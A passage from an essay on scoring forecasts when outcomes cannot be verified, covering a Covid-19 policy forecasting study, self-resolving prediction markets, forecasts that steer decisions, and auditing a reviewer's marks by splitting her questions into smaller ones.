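Predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting reality on the central forecasts, and slightly worse on the whole range (*p* = 0.03). But the superforecasters' own prizes depended on the real outcomes, so the experiment shows that people make good forecasts when they predict experts who have an incentive to be accurate. On a question that will never be resolved, the experts would lack that incentive too.

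A second study came closer to this situation. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted the number of American Covid-19 deaths under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly for 2020, with a correlation of 0.83.

The forecasters' agreement didn't make their baseline forecasts accurate, and those were the only ones that could be checked against what happened. Their median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021, they predicted about 110,000, but there were nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Their ranking of policies could still be good, since it depends on differences between forecasts. Later research supported parts of it, such as the small effect of banning large gatherings. It found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the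 best single policy, though the version they considered was stricter than most real orders.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. One reason to do so is private information. For example, a forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language should ignore it in their forecast if the other team won't see it. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. But this assumes that their chances are independent, and they could all miss it for the same reason, such as not reading the language.

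### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people forecast one after another, each seeing the earlier forecasts. The market has a small chance of closing after each forecast, and when it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the real outcome. The organiser pays most people for improving on the forecast before theirs, as in Hanson's scoring, and pays the last few a flat fee.

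Suppose someone moves the forecast from 50% to 70%, and the market eventually closes at 80%. They earn

0.8 × log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.24 points.

The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some information of their own, so their forecast should be a reasonable substitute for the truth. An early forecaster might try to mislead them, but other people will have added their own information in between. If the organiser sets a 4% chance of the market closing after each forecast, it lasts for 25 forecasts on average. If the last five forecasters receive a flat fee, each person has about an 82% chance of being paid based on the final forecast.

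Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then a stable strategy. They assume that everyone is perfectly rational, starts with the same beliefs, and has information whose errors are independent of everyone else's. The last assumption excludes the case where every forecaster relies on the faulty technique. In that case, the final forecast repeats the technique's error with more confidence.

The crowd can also settle on a wrong answer. Suppose someone moves the forecast to 99%, and everyone expects it to stay there. A person who honestly moves it to 70% loses about 0.45 points if the market closes at 99%. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that people who only repeat a forecast earn nothing, so they have a reason to prefer that everyone forecast honestly, but no one can bring that about alone.

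They leave experiments to future work, and there is little other evidence. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on replications that predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. This doesn't show that a market works when it settles on its own price, because the traders had expected real results to settle it. The survey compares an ordinary market that settles this way to a bubble, since nothing outside the market gives the shares any value.

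Srinivasan and colleagues also mention that the organiser could give the final places to trusted people. If the reviewer took the last place and did her own research first, the earlier forecasters would again be predicting a judge's verdict. This seems safer than relying on the crowd to settle its own forecasts when a careful verdict is possible but takes a lot of work.

### When forecasts steer decisions

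A forecast can be accurate and still be a poor guide to action. Suppose severe and mild epidemics are equally likely, and governments are much more likely to require masks in a severe one.

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mask rule | 90% | 10% |
| Deaths with the rule | 300 | 75 |
| Deaths without it | 400 | 100 |

The rule prevents a quarter of deaths in either case. But an honest forecaster would predict about 278 deaths if there is a mask rule and 130 if there isn't, because a mask rule is a sign that the epidemic is severe. A government that compared the two forecasts would conclude that the rule increases deaths.

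The government could fix this by tossing a coin to decide whether to adopt the rule. If the organiser scored only the forecasts for decisions made this way, the forecasts would be about 188 deaths with the rule and 250 without it. Governments are unlikely to make such decisions at random, but a research funder could decide a small share of its grants this way. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. This is the right question, but no outcome can show which answer is correct, so they have to score forecasters against each other.

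Decisions can also make forecasts come true. Suppose any research group produces papers worth a 7 if it gets funding and a 5 if it doesn't. Forecasters predict a 7 for some groups and a 5 for the rest, and a university funds the groups with the higher forecasts. Every forecast is then correct, although the forecasts contain no information about which groups were better.

### Does splitting the question help?

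None of the scoring methods can make a judge wiser, but splitting her question might. It could improve the verdicts that she gives in audits, and forecasts could then extend those better verdicts to other papers. A combined system for 5,000 papers might work like this:

1. Forecasters predict the mark that the reviewer would give each paper with help.
2. The organiser draws a few papers at random.
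3. Helpers answer small questions about those papers, such as whether the calculations are right. They don't see the authors' names.
4. The reviewer checks the answers, forms an overall view and gives a mark, which settles the forecasts.
5. A second judge repeats some of the audits with different helpers and much more time.

In the example at the start of the section, hiding the names from the reviewer too could remove the extra mark for famous laboratories. The forecasters would then learn to predict a 7 for papers A and B. The two extra marks for the standard technique would disappear only if someone asked whether the technique works and a helper could find out, and nobody will ask if the people choosing the questions all trust it.

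*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, takes a similar approach to a narrower task, testing whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to split the grading into 8,316 small requirements, then compared language models' grades with those of human experts. The best model scored 0.83 on F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. This shows that splitting a verdict can make it easier to predict. However, the people and the models graded from the same list of requirements, so the test couldn't reveal anything important that the list left out.

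In the combined system, an obfuscated argument could still get past the reviewer and her helpers, and it would then affect the forecasts for thousands of papers instead of a single mark. Improving the helpers would also change her marks, so the forecasters' old track record would be a less reliable guide until she had done more audits.

Forecasters would still have reason to predict the system's mistakes. One who noticed the clash of temperatures in the chemistry example, but couldn't tell the reviewer, would do best to predict that she would miss it. If forecasters could send her comments, the same forecaster could predict a low mark and then point out the problem, which would help them both. But other forecasters could use comments to mislead her.
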